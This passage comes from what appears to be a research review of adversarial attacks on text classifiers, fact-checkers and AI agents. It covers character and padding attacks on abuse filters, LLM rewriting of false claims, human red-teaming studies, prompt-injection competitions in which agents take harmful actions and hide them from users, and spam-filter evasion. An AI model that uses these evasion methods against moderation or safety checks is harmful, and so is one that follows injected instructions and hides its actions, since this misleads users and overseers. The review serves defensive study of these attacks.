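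TextFooler's results are much lower than the 85% it achieved on film reviews when it could see BERT's scores. The experiment changed both the access and the tasks, so it can't show how much of the drop is due to the missing scores. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026), a rerun of an earlier test of hate-speech detectors, suggests that access matters a great deal. Against a moderation model, TextFooler succeeded 96.5% of the time with an average of 296 queries, and PWWS succeeded 85.0% of the time with an average of 446. So abusive text is not inherently hard for these methods to attack.

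### Does the message survive?

For abuse and fake reviews, Chen and colleagues also checked validity. For each attack and task, three annotators compared 100 altered texts with the originals and scored them 2 if the harmful meaning was fully intact, 1 if it was ambiguous and 0 if it was gone. The share of texts that scored 2 can't be more than half the average score, which gives a ceiling on the successes that a real attacker could use:

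| Attack | Success on Jigsaw2018 | Average validity, abuse (0 to 2) | Success with meaning intact, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROCKET | 64.2% | 1.98 | 63.6% |
| DeepWordBug | 57.6% | 1.03 | 29.7% |
| SememePSO | 51.9% | 0.69 | 17.9% |
| BERT-Attack | 40.4% | 0.35 | 7.1% |
| PWWS | 20.2% | 0.94 | 9.5% |
| TextFooler | 12.5% | 0.87 | 5.4% |

The last column assumes that the scores, which cover both abuse datasets, hold for Jigsaw2018 alone. On HSOL, the same adjustment changes which attack ranks first. DeepWordBug led with 85.4% before the adjustment, but it can have fooled the classifier with the insult intact on at most 44% of the tweets, compared with about 72% for ROCKET.

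ROCKET and BERT-Attack had nearly equal success rates on CGFake, but ROCKET's altered fake reviews scored 1.78 for validity and BERT-Attack's scored 0.45. Given those scores, at most 87% of ROCKET's attacks and 21% of BERT-Attack's both fooled the classifier and kept the review's meaning. BERT-Attack clearly won on SATNews, but that win is unconfirmed because nobody scored the altered satire for validity. If BERT-Attack kept the meaning no more often there than in fake reviews, its success rate would fall from 30.6% to at most 6.9%.

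BERT-Attack does badly because the words most likely to trigger an abuse filter are the abusive ones, and replacing them removes the abuse. But word substitution doesn't have to do this so often. In *TaeBench*, Zhu, Bespalov and colleagues (2024) ran 25 variants of existing attacks on small toxicity classifiers and collected 936,742 altered texts. People judged 88.5% of a random sample of 200 still toxic and 79.6% natural. This was an easier test, since a text can stay toxic after losing the original insult. Most of the variants also limited changes to a tenth of the words, and BERT-Attack was not among them. Its score of 0.35 reflects one aggressive attack working without confidence values, so the scores of 0.87 for TextFooler and 0.94 for PWWS are a better guide to other word-substitution attacks.

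### How realistic is ROCKET?

The published example of a "real-world attack" ends with three copies of the word "peace", but in the experiment ROCKET added 180 copies to every abusive text. With spaces, these come to 1,080 characters. The average edit distance between an original tweet and its altered version (the number of characters inserted, deleted or replaced) was 1,083, so nearly all of the change was padding. An ordinary tweet in 2022 was limited to 280 characters, so nobody could have posted the altered versions.

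The padding also explains why ROCKET's versions of the tweets scored as far more fluent than the originals. Chen and colleagues measured fluency by perplexity, which is low when a language model can easily predict a text. The hundredth "peace" in a row is very easy to predict. This is a simpler explanation than the one they suspect, which is that language models have seen a lot of informal writing that resembles ROCKET's output. On Amazon-LB, where ROCKET added only a few words, perplexity rose steeply. A tester who used perplexity to measure naturalness would therefore have approved the padded tweets, which were the least natural texts in the experiment.

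ROCKET's rules come from real evasion attempts, practitioners' experience, academic papers, reports from attack competitions and the researchers' own intuition. The paper shows five real cases, all in Chinese, which include altered characters and added distractions, but it doesn't count how often people use each trick. The researchers chose the padding word and the number of copies for each task partly by how well the attack performed with them. An amateur would have to use queries to find such settings, and the reported averages don't include those queries.

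Another limitation, which Chen and colleagues acknowledge, is that they tested only BERT-base, because ten datasets had used up their computing resources. The attacks could rank differently on a model that handles misspellings better or gives less weight to padding.

Chen and colleagues tried only one defense, a word-substitution detector that looks for words that are rare in the training data and tries to replace them with more common ones. On HSOL it caught 86% of TextFooler's successful attacks and 90% of PWWS's, but only 30% of ROCKET's and 1.4% of DeepWordBug's at the higher setting. It also caught only 34% of the successful attacks by BERT-Attack, a word-level method, on HSOL and 22% on Jigsaw2018, almost the same as for ROCKET. Chen and colleagues therefore aren't quite right to conclude that DeepWordBug and ROCKET consistently do better against the detector than word-level attacks.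 On CGFake it caught few attacks of any kind.

Unsurprisingly, a tool for finding unusual words misses padding made of common ones. A company worried about ROCKET would more likely try a spelling checker and a rule against endless repetition, and the experiment includes neither. It does show that a defense can look strong against synonym swaps but offer little protection against a cruder attack on the same filter.

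### How many tries does an attacker get?

ROCKET needs few queries by the standards of published attacks, but 79 versions of the same insult is still a lot to send to a moderated site. Rusert and Srinivasan (2022), in *Don't sweat the small stuff, classify the rest*, argue that a site could easily spot somebody submitting hundreds of texts that differ by a word or so. They conclude that an attacker's only practical option is to try out the changes on a private copy of the site's model.

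*Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) supports part of this argument with experiments on image classifiers. Its detector, trained to notice runs of similar queries, easily caught the leading attacks of the time. But the paper also develops a way for attackers to disguise their queries, and *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) considers attackers who mix in harmless queries or use several accounts. Sending hundreds of similar queries is therefore risky for an attacker, but still possible.

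A fixed query budget is one way to build that risk into a test. *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models* (Przybyła, McGill and Saggion, 2024) starts from estimates that social media sites allow 10 to 100 posts a day, and limits its attacks to 50 queries. At 50 queries a day, ROCKET's average number of queries on Jigsaw2018 would take less than two days and BERT-Attack's about nine. The budget is realistic, but Przybyła et al. still give their attacks the victim model's confidence values, which is not realistic feedback.

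Rusert and Srinivasan assume that the attacker has an exact copy of the classifier, which favors the attacker. Their defense, Sample Shielding, draws many random samples of about 30% of the text, so most samples miss most of the altered words. It classifies each sample and takes a majority vote. On IMDB reviews, TextFooler fooled an unprotected BERT 99% of the time. When the site used the defense and the attacker didn't know about it, the success rate fell to 14%.

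When the attacker knew about the defense and practiced against a copy that included it, TextFooler beat the copy on 78% of the reviews, but only 6% of the same altered texts got through when submitted to the site. The edits had been tuned to the samples the copy drew, and the site drew new ones. If the researchers had let the attacker query the site directly and stopped at the first success, as most papers do, they would have reported a success rate of around 78%.

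However, an attacker with a private copy can run it as often as they like, and could keep editing until the text passes on many fresh draws. Rusert and Srinivasan didn't test this. The defense also depends on the attacker changing very little. If an attacker added ROCKET's 180 words of padding to a 14-word insult, a 30% sample would have about 58 words, about 54 of them padding, so the vote would probably favor the attacker.

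In practice, the attacker's copy of the target model is rarely exact, and a poor copy may be useless. In *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation* (2025), attacks built on BERT and RoBERTa had almost no effect on Llama Guard 2, a much larger safety model from Meta. The larger model was still vulnerable, since an attack with access to its internals succeeded on 80.45% of 2,000 examples. But that attack altered the numbers that represent the words, which nobody can do by typing.

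Some attacks transfer better between models. After the label check, the attacks that Lan and colleagues tuned on Jev had combined success rates of 12.5% to 22.5% on five other decision models, between a third and three-fifths of the rate on Jev.

Zhu and colleagues took altered texts that had fooled their small classifiers and ran them through real moderation tools. OpenAI's moderation service missed 36.4% of the altered tweets, compared with 24.9% of the original toxic tweets. On Wikipedia comments, it missed 21.7% of the altered texts and 24.1% of the originals, so the alterations gained the attacker nothing. Another tool, Detoxify, missed 9.1% of the original comments and 36.2% of the altered ones. A success rate from a copied model means little unless we also know the share of unaltered texts that the real system misses.

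### Ten tries against a fact-checker

By 2025, an attacker who could make only a few queries could use a language model to carry out the attack. Bethany, Choo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines*, on systems that take a short claim, search for evidence and return "true" or "false". The claims were 500 political statements that the fact-checking organization PolitiFact had already rated.

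One copy of OpenAI's GPT-4o rewrites the claim. A program checks that the new version is coherent and still makes the same claim, and the fact-checker gives its verdict. If the attempt fails, a second copy of GPT-4o uses the history of attempts to revise the first copy's instructions. The attack is limited to ten queries per claim, has access only to the verdicts, and costs 30 to 50 cents.

For comparison, the researchers ran four token-level attacks, which change individual words or characters: TextFooler, CLARE, TextBugger and DeepWordBug. These attacks need confidence values, which the fact-checkers don't provide, so the researchers ran them on a surrogate, a RoBERTa model trained on similar claims.

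| Fact-checking system | Rewriting, with revised instructions | Rewriting, with fixed instructions | Best token-level attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity (commercial, live web search) | 19.95% | 14.55% | 1.16% |
| ICL (Google search and Qwen2-VL-72B) | 30.35% | 20.11% | 3.90% |
| Verifact (Google search and GPT-4o-mini) | 40.34% | 35.92% | 2.18% |
| ClaimBuster (older, matches keywords) | 97.02% | 95.02% | 26.56% |

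The ClaimBuster result is weak evidence about deception because the system often answered that it didn't have enough information, and the researchers counted this as an error. Somebody spreading a false claim wants the verdict "true", and an answer of "not enough information" is much less useful to them. The other three systems were modern when the experiment took place, but that was earlier than the paper's date suggests, since Bethany and Chiang (2025) had reported the same success rates in a preprint, *CAMOUFLAGE*, the year before. GPT-4o-mini is far behind the models available in late 2026, and nobody has shown that the rates would hold on a current one.

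Rewriting does far better than token-level attacks, but Bethany and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is uneven. The rewriter gets feedback from the real target, while the token-level attacks are tuned to fool a small RoBERTa model and may not fool a system that searches the web. The researchers respond that rewriting works even with fixed instructions, with success rates of 14.55% to 35.92% on the three modern systems, and conclude that most of the gap comes from rewriting rather than access to the target.

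That doesn't follow, because with fixed instructions the attack still gets ten tries at the real system and stops when one works. The control shows how much the revised instructions add, which is fairly little. To separate the effect of rewriting from that of access to the real system, the researchers could have tuned the rewrites on the RoBERTa surrogate, or sent ten word-swapped versions of each claim straight to the fact-checkers. A large part of the gap probably comes from rewriting, since a claim with one word changed should retrieve much the same evidence, but the experiment doesn't measure how much.

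Submitting each unaltered claim ten times would also have helped, by showing how often repetition alone changes the verdict. Systems that search the web and generate text can give different answers to the same question. If Perplexity's verdict flipped at random on 2.2% of tries, ten independent tries would fool it 20% of the time with no rewriting. Random flips are probably rarer than that, since the token-level attacks had very low success rates. Lan and colleagues did rerun unaltered inputs in their tests on Jev, and their combined attacks beat that baseline on every group of tasks.

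### Limits on meaning instead of words

The rewriter can change every word, reorder the sentence and make it half as long again, but it isn't unconstrained. For a claim X, the set of texts it may submit successfully is roughly

M(X) = { X′ : s₁(X, X′) ≥ 0.61, s₂(X, X′) ≥ 0.77, and two language-model checks accept X′ }

Here s₁ and s₂ are similarity scores from two different models. One language-model check tests whether the core claim is unchanged, and the other tests whether the text is coherent. This is a perturbation set like the one Ye and colleagues built from synonyms, except that it limits changes in meaning.

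A limit on meaning is much closer than a word list to the real constraint on somebody spreading a false claim. But nobody can list the members of M(X) or compute a range over them, so the methods that certify models against synonym tables can't be applied. The set also changes whenever a tester switches judging models, which makes results from different papers harder to compare.

How well the limit works depends on the checks. Three annotators judged 200 pairs of claims and rewrites, and the researchers set the thresholds so that no pair the annotators rejected would pass. This is more careful than the procedure in most attack papers. But the pairs came from a separate validation set, the annotators often disagreed about whether the meaning was the same, and no person checked the rewrites that fooled the fact-checkers. Przybyła and colleagues note that in an earlier attack competition, automatic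 measures of meaning agreed poorly with human judgment.

Successful rewrites used "might", "reportedly" and "potentially" more often than the original claims did. Such words can change whether a claim is true, though Bethany and colleagues treat them as a change of style. Suppose a newspaper reported that a senator took a bribe, but the senator never did. "The senator took a bribe" is then false, while "the senator reportedly took a bribe" is true, and a fact-checker is correct to give them different verdicts. Some of the 20% to 40% may therefore be correct answers that the test counted as errors, as with word swaps that change the label.

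The hedged version may still serve the attacker, because many readers will remember the bribe and forget the "reportedly". If so, the attack changes the literal claim but not the impression readers keep, and checking the core claim won't distinguish it from a faithful rewording.

The proposed defense fits this reading. Before a claim is checked, GPT-4o rewrites it in plain language and removes ambiguous qualifiers. This cut the attack's success rate from 30.35% to 10.57% on ICL, from 40.34% to 20.77% on Verifact, and from 19.95% to 10.43% on Perplexity. But if a removed qualifier changed the claim's meaning, the fact-checker would be judging something the author didn't write. The attacker's rewrites were also made before the defense was in place, so the figures don't show how often an attacker with ten tries against the defended system would succeed.

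ROCKET's padded tweets would almost certainly fail the other experiment's coherence check, and ROCKET never rewords a sentence. Both experiments aim to be realistic, but each leaves out the other's attacks because a false claim has to convince its readers, while an insult doesn't.

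## Attacks written by people

TextFooler differs from a human attacker in that a program chooses its words and its rules allow only one-for-one swaps. Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) separated these differences in *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* by having people attack a film-review classifier under the same rules as the programs.

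### People who may only swap words

The researchers collected 170 altered IMDB reviews from 43 crowd workers. Workers could replace words but not add or delete any, and were told to keep the sentiment and grammar intact. After each edit, they saw the confidence of the victim model, a version of RoBERTa. The screen also highlighted the words that most influenced its prediction. Other people then rated the altered reviews, along with versions of the same reviews altered by four attack programs.

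| Attacker | Success rate | Successes that kept the original label | Both, roughly | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 48.8% | 58% | 28% | 10.9 |
| BAE | 43.0% | 82% | 35% | 293 |
| GeneticAttack | 38.2% | 86% | 33% | 3,558 |
| TextFooler | 99.4% | 93% | 92% | 515 |
| SememePSO | 100% | 82% | 82% | 140,956 |

The fourth column is the product of the two before it. It is approximate because the researchers left out texts whose average sentiment rating was exactly at the midpoint of the scale.

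People did no better than the two weaker programs and far worse than TextFooler. One likely reason is that the programs have filters to reject bad swaps, while people had only their instructions. Filters matter here because the easiest way to make a model less sure that a review is negative is to make the review less negative. Inexperience probably doesn't explain the result, since academics who work on language processing succeeded even less often than the crowd workers.

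The researchers found no significant difference in naturalness between people's successful attacks and the programs'. But they compared only attacks that had kept the label, which left at most about 48 by people, so they could easily have missed a moderate difference.

Mozes and colleagues emphasize how few queries people needed, but their count leaves out the queries used to produce the highlighting. Ranking every word of a 200-word review takes about 200 queries, and the counts for TextFooler and BAE include their own rankings. Adding the omitted queries would bring the human count much closer to BAE's 293.

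In *Identifying Human Strategies for Generating Word-Level Adversarial Examples*, Mozes, Kleinberg and Griffin (2022) found that people chose replacements closer in frequency to the original words than TextFooler did. In the model's training data, the original word was typically about 1.8 times as common as a person's replacement and about 12 times as common as TextFooler's. A detector that looks for rare words, like the one Chen and colleagues tried, would therefore probably catch fewer of the human swaps. The evidence comes from one set of film reviews, and the researchers knew nothing about the workers' language skills.

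Before the main task, the same workers practiced by writing their own reviews to fool the model, and 80% of these succeeded, compared with 49% for the careful word swaps. Neither figure accounts for whether readers agreed with the intended label. Allowing only word swaps seems to handicap people more than it handicaps TextFooler.

### Write, check and try again

Researchers can also drop the rule and let people write whatever they like. Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial NLI*, did this for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a sentence follows from a passage. Each round of their procedure had five steps:

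1. A worker receives a passage and a target label, and writes a sentence to match. Given the passage, the sentence must be definitely correct, definitely incorrect, or neither.
2. The model reads the passage and the sentence, and the worker sees the probability it gives each label.
3. If the model picks the target label, the worker tries again, up to 5 times in the first round and 10 in later ones. If the model picks another label, the worker explains why it may have gone wrong.
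4. Two other people check the label of each sentence that fooled the model, and a third settles disagreements.
5. The researchers train a stronger model on the results and start the next round.

One passage describes a goose that runs onto a rugby field while the crowd chants its name. A worker wrote that the crowd believed they knew the goose's name. The statement is definitely correct, but the model answered "neither". No synonym table would produce this attack, because the difficulty lies in what chanting a name implies.

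| Round | Model | Apparent errors | Confirmed errors | Median tries | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | BERT | 29.7% | 18.3% | 2 | 125 seconds |
| 2 | RoBERTa | 16.6% | 8.1% | 4 | 189 seconds |
| 3 | RoBERTa, with more training data | 17.5% | 8.6% | 4 | 157 seconds |

Checkers confirmed 62% of the apparent errors in the first round and only about half in the other two. So attacks that people write freely, like the automatic attacks behind AdvGLUE, often have a wrong or disputed label. Without the checks, the success rate in the later rounds would have been about twice as high.

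Fooling the model became harder after the first round, but the conditions also changed. The cap on tries doubled, pay went up, and the third round added news, fiction and other new kinds of passage. The confirmed error rate rose from 8.1% in the second round to 8.6% in the third, but the third-round rate on Wikipedia passages alone was 6.9%, so the rise reflects the new material rather than a weaker model.

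The examples also depend on the model that people wrote them against. BERT scores zero on the first round's test set because the researchers kept only sentences that had fooled it. RoBERTa, trained on the same data, scores 47.6%, far below its 92.6% on ordinary examples from SNLI, so many of the attacks exposed weaknesses the two models share. But selecting examples that fooled BERT makes the set unfair for comparing it with RoBERTa.

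*Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) turned the procedure into a public platform with four tasks. People found confirmed errors at rates from 33% for language inference to 44% for hate speech, the only task of the four with an obvious adversary. For hate speech, the team hired and trained analysts to write new material over four rounds, and retrained the model after each round. The final model scored 94% on HateCheck, a separate set of diagnostic tests, so the training helped on texts that the analysts hadn't written.

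For sentiment, some workers edited a sentence from a real review and others wrote from scratch. Those who edited produced more varied attacks. Starting from existing text is evidently not a handicap if attackers are free to change it, and these workers usually changed a lot.

### Twenty rounds

An example from Adversarial NLI cost about $1.00, compared with about $0.50 for one from SNLI, so developers need to know whether adversarial examples train better models. *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (Wallace, Williams and colleagues, 2021) compared three groups of workers. Each group wrote 11,000 sentences about the same ten passages over 20 rounds. One group worked without a model, another attacked a model that never changed, and the third attacked a model that the researchers retrained after every round.

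The researchers then took models trained on each group's sentences and tested them on nearly 1,000 examples that experts had written without trying to fool any model. Models trained on the third group's sentences were 84.4% accurate and made 26% fewer errors than models trained on the first group's ordinary sentences, which implies about 79% accuracy for the first group. People scored 93.2%. For the first four rounds, however, the ordinary sentences worked best, so a small project might gain nothing from the extra spending.

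The benefit also shrank when the researchers trained a newer model, ALBERT, on the same sentences. Accuracy was 85.8% against 83.1%, or 16% fewer errors. On outside test collections, none of the three datasets gave an advantage. In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned workers to write questions with or without a model to fool. Models trained on the adversarial questions usually did better on other adversarial sets, but worse on a varied collection of outside datasets.

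### A filter that should never fail

*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) used human attackers to look for very rare failures. Its system, built at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, adds one sentence to a short story excerpt and must not introduce an injury to any character. A classifier filters the proposed sentences, and contractors searched for injuries it would let through.

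Some contractors had a tool that highlighted important words. Clicking a word brought up plausible replacements, sorted by how far each would lower the classifier's injury score. This is close to TextFooler's search, except that the contractor decided which swaps left the injury in the story and could also rewrite anything by hand.

Contractors attacking the original classifier took an average of 20 minutes per failure without the tool and 13 with it. After the researchers trained the classifier on earlier attacks, the averages rose to 44 and 26 minutes. Random testing would not have revealed the change, because every version of the classifier missed two or three of the 2,447 texts containing injuries in a random sample of 100,033.

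It is less clear how much safer the filter had become. Most of the failures the contractors found were borderline, such as a story that only implies a death, and the researchers found more blatant ones with the same tool. Four months after the paper, Ziegler wrote in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* (2022) that the project had fallen well short of its aim. A colleague had needed only about 40 minutes to get an extremely graphic injury past the filter. Ziegler also suspected that much of the measured gain came from the filter learning to recognize the contractors' style of attack. The times may therefore have doubled mainly because the contractors' usual tricks had stopped working.

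### Competitions against AI agents

Public competitions attract far more attackers. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one from spring 2025 with a prize pool of $171,800. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get AI agents running on 22 models to break their rules in simulated jobs. Over 62,000 attempts succeeded, and every model failed repeatedly on every type of violation the organizers tested.

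A later competition dealt only with prompt injection. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 of the attempts succeeded. Success rates per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newer models have replaced both and may do better. When the researchers reran a selection of the successful attacks, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro.

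In most scenarios, the agent had to take a harmful action and then give the user a reply that didn't reveal it. So this competition required attackers to hide the agent's action, but not the wording of the attack. That is a more plausible requirement than a limit on word changes, because a user who reads only the final reply never sees the planted text.

Participants could also see the whole conversation before writing their attack, and the organizers had switched off the extra filters that some companies use. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their rates an upper bound for single-turn attacks. Real attackers do usually know less, but the rates include every failed attempt by people who were still learning, so an experienced attacker with the same information could succeed more often than average.

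Success rates can also differ widely between goals when the average rate per attempt is low. Participants made about 12,000 attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 but succeeded in only 13 of the 37 scenarios. If every attempt had an independent 0.5% chance, the average rate, an attacker would have an even chance of success after about 139 tries. A persistent attacker would succeed much sooner than that in some of the 13 scenarios, and might never succeed in the other 24.

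### Why the rates are hard to compare

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) treat an attack success rate as an estimate of a quantity that depends on the attackers' goals, the conditions they work under and the definition of success. They find that comparisons of attacks often use rates that estimate different quantities, which is like comparing one drug's two-year survival rate with another's three-year rate.

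Reported success rates also depend on the denominator. The spring 2025 competition recorded 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts, or 3.4%, but the paper gives an average success rate of 12.7%, apparently because it divides by user sessions, which can contain many attempts. Similarly, almost all of Dynabench's language-inference examples seem to come from Adversarial NLI, but Kiela and colleagues report a confirmed error rate of 33.2% for them, and Nie and colleagues report 9.5%. Nie and colleagues probably divide by every sentence that workers tried, and Kiela and colleagues by only those that the researchers kept.

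With human attackers, the conditions include who they are, what they earn and how long they have been practicing:

- *Skill.* Dziemian and colleagues found five families of near-identical attacks that worked on several models and scenarios. In four of them, a single person had written every attack, including the family that worked in 21 scenarios. Had that one participant stayed home, several models would have looked safer.
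- *Pay.* *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) describes a competition with a $200 prize for the shortest successful prompt in each challenge, which encourages brevity. A prize for the total number of successes would draw people to the weakest models.
- *Timing.* OpenAI's o3 joined the spring 2025 competition late, when participants had already learned what worked. Its high success rate may partly reflect their practice.

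*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) warns that small tests add statistical uncertainty. Suppose 100 attempts to break a new defense all fail. If the true success rate were 3%, this would happen about 5% of the time, because 0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. A test of that size can't reliably distinguish a defense that fails once in 50 attempts from one that fails once in 5,000.

Word substitution avoids most of these problems because fatigue, practice and prizes don't affect TextFooler, and anyone can run it on two defenses with the same settings. Researchers who use human attackers have to create equal conditions deliberately.

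### Ways to equalize the effort

Each day, Ziegler and colleagues randomly assigned every contractor to one version of the classifier, without revealing which, so that all versions received about the same amount of working time. They fixed the time rather than the number of attacks because some contractors might be better against one version than another. A full day also gave contractors time to learn that version's weaknesses. Competitions can use some of these controls. Dziemian and colleagues hid the models' names and shuffled their order for each participant, but participants could still switch models whenever they liked, and some models received many more attempts than others.

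Another remedy is to collect successful attacks once and run them on every model. The organizers of the spring 2025 competition tested 19 models with 4,700 selected attacks and reported success after 1, 10 and 100 queries. With one query, models failed on 20% to 60% of the behaviors. With 10 queries, most models failed on close to 100%. Reporting results for several query limits lets readers choose the limit that fits the attacker they expect, but a test that nearly every model fails can't be used to rank them.

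The choice of models used to collect the attacks can bias such a test. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe, attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked on other models 44% to 81% of the time, but none of those that had beaten Qwen3 VL worked on Opus. A collection made mostly from attacks on weak models therefore makes strong models look more robust than they are. It can also change how the other models rank. Gemini 2.5 Pro was easily the weakest model in the competition, but on the shared attacks it did better than Qwen3 VL and Amazon's Nova Premier. Many attacks failed when the researchers reran them on the same model they had beaten, so each attack needs several runs.

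Models also have to remain available for retesting. *Dynaboard* (Ma, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) proposes that researchers upload the model itself instead of reporting its scores, so that the platform can test both old and new models against any attack. Kiela and colleagues propose scoring each model on all earlier rounds as well as the latest, to detect when fixing new weaknesses brings back old ones.

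Developers can prepare for any stored collection of attacks, just as they can for a synonym table, while real attackers can use attacks outside it. Dziemian and colleagues point out that attackers who adapted to a defense have broken defenses with a reported attack success rate of 0%. New defenses therefore need testing against new human attacks, preferably with the time to first success recorded as well as the success rate.

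That measure has to include the time spent by people who never succeed. Suppose ten people attack each of two filters for up to an hour (invented numbers). All ten beat the first filter after 30 minutes, while one person beats the second after 20 minutes and the other nine fail. The second filter looks weaker if only the successful attempts are averaged. Dividing the total time by the number of successes, as Ziegler and colleagues did, gives 30 minutes for the first filter and more than nine hours for the second.

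## Observed attackers and real edits

Spammers, phishers and people who evade moderation attack models for their own reasons, without the invitation or the list of permitted changes that competition organizers give entrants. The oldest records of their methods come from email.

### Good words and bad spelling

*Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) describes two ways spammers adapted to filters. After filters learned that "Viagra" mostly appears in spam, spammers started to write "vi@gra". They also added words that filters had learned to associate with legitimate mail, which Lowd and Meek call a good word attack and rank among the most common techniques of the time.

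To see how well it could work, they trained two kinds of filter on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labeled. Both filters give each word a weight, which is positive if the word is typical of spam and negative if it is typical of legitimate mail. The filter adds up the weights and blocks the message if the total is above a threshold, so a spammer has to add enough negative weight to get below it. The table gives the number of extra words that would get half of the blocked spam through:

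| How the spammer chooses words | Naive Bayes filter | Maximum entropy filter | Test messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common English words | 898 | 845 | None |
| Words much commoner in ordinary English than in spam | 112 | 149 | None |
| The first good words that testing finds | 59 | 20 | 3,083 and 4,262 |
| The best good words that testing finds | 29 | 9 | 61,982 and 68,987 |

The first two rows use the best of four word lists for each filter, and a spammer wouldn't know which list that was. Random dictionary words made a message look more like spam, probably because so many spammers were already using them.

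The testing method needs only the filter's decisions. The spammer takes a message that the filter accepts, removes its words one at a time, then adds words from a blocked message until the filter blocks it. The message is now so close to the threshold that adding one good word can make the filter accept it again, so the spammer can test every word in the dictionary this way. TextFooler works very poorly without confidence values because changing one word in an ordinary message rarely changes the decision. Starting from a message near the threshold avoids this problem.

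A spammer may need thousands of test messages to build the list, but can then use it in every message. Lowd and Meek consider 100,000 tests reasonable for getting 10 million emails past a filter, while even 10,000 might be too many if the filter protects only 1,000 accounts. TextFooler has to start its search again with each new text. Most attack papers count queries per text, which overstates how many queries a reusable attack needs for each message.

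The only effective defense they found was to retrain the filter often. Before retraining, the third method in the table made one filter block 63% less spam and the other almost 100% less. After retraining on spam that contained the added words, both filters did about as well as they had before the attack. But the test attack drew on the same word lists as the retraining data, so the result shows that words stop working once the filter has been retrained on them, not that it can withstand new ones. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) describes another proposal, to treat common words as neutral because attackers can easily guess them.

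Misspelling called for a different response. *Spam Filtering using Inexact String Matching*, by Sculley, Wachman and Brodley, lists the 25 most common versions of "Viagra" in a 2005 collection of spam, including "Viaggra", "V|agra" and "via gra", and there were hundreds of others. A filter that treats each version as a separate word has to learn each one separately, and some hardly ever occur.

Their filter breaks the text into short overlapping runs of characters instead. With runs of three, "Viagra" becomes "Via", "iag", "agr" and "gra", and "Viaggra" still contains three of the four. The filter also matches runs that differ by one character at a fixed position. It came second overall in a 2006 spam-filtering competition. The next year's entry from the same university, *Relaxed Online SVMs*, reports that runs of four characters consistently worked best on spam.

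This defense doesn't need a table of permitted changes, unlike the certificates against synonym swaps. It also records only whether a run of characters occurs, not how often, so it would treat ROCKET's 180 copies of "peace" much the same as two. But it offers no protection against a true synonym such as "sildenafil", the generic name for Viagra, which shares no three-letter run with "Viagra".

Nearly two decades later, spammers were still using both tricks. Google (2023) names lookalike letters, invisible characters and keyword stuffing as methods people use against its text filters. Gmail's engineers replaced the component that turns text into numbers with one designed to tolerate typos and altered characters. The spam detection rate rose by 38%, and the filter flagged 19.4% fewer legitimate messages. Those figures cover all mail, so they don't show how much of the gain came from catching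 disguised messages.

### "Real attackers guess"

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) asked whether criminals use the methods that researchers study. A gradient measures how a model's output would respond to a small change in each part of the input, and calculating one exactly requires access to the model's internals. At a seminar that Apruzzese and colleagues attended, people from industry said, "Real attackers guess". The team also searched a public database of AI incidents and found none that involved adversarial examples.

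Three case studies support this. In the first, a security company supplied data from its phishing detector, which checks whether a web page looks like a well-known brand's site. In July 2022, the detector gave uncertain results for about 9,000 phishing pages. The vast majority were unlike anything in its training data. Pages in a small sample of the others used low-effort tactics that have been around for decades.

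The second case is Facebook's spam detection system, which has four layers. The first layers stop attacks that depend on volume, including those that send many queries. Deep learning is most useful in the last layer, which few events reach. The system also doesn't respond instantly, so spammers may not know which of their actions it reacted to, or even that a model was involved. This hinders any attack that relies on feedback, including one that needs only the model's decisions.

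The third is a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-place team used 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied on their knowledge of phishing rather than an algorithm. An attack that saves queries can therefore take a lot of time, which a query count doesn't measure.

The paper's case studies count against word substitution attacks because crude tactics often work and real systems give attackers little feedback to search with. The title's point about gradients counts against them less than it seems to, since TextFooler, PWWS and BERT-Attack don't compute gradients either.

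The phishing data also leaves out pages that the detector confidently called harmless, because the company's staff looked at pages only when the detector was unsure. If somebody had optimized a page well enough to get that result, the staff would never have seen it. Apruzzese and colleagues admit that they can't prove their claim. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats the claim for network intrusion, but cites earlier work by Apruzzese and others and adds no new observations.

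In *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?*, Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues (2023) showed 126 people real phishing pages that had slipped past a company's detector, without telling them the study was about phishing. Most of the pages the company supplied were poorly made. Participants easily recognized some of the pages they saw as phishing, but other pages fooled nearly everyone, including IT experts. Crude pages may therefore be common without working well, which supports the view that deceivers need their work to look natural.

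### Advertisements that nobody tried to disguise from people

In *Stealthy Porn*, Yuan, Tang and colleagues (2019) studied attackers who used pornographic pictures to advertise illicit goods and services on two Chinese platforms, Baidu Tieba and Sina Weibo. These attackers worked with images rather than text, but much like spammers, they had to get past automatic filters while still appealing to viewers and giving them a way to contact the seller.

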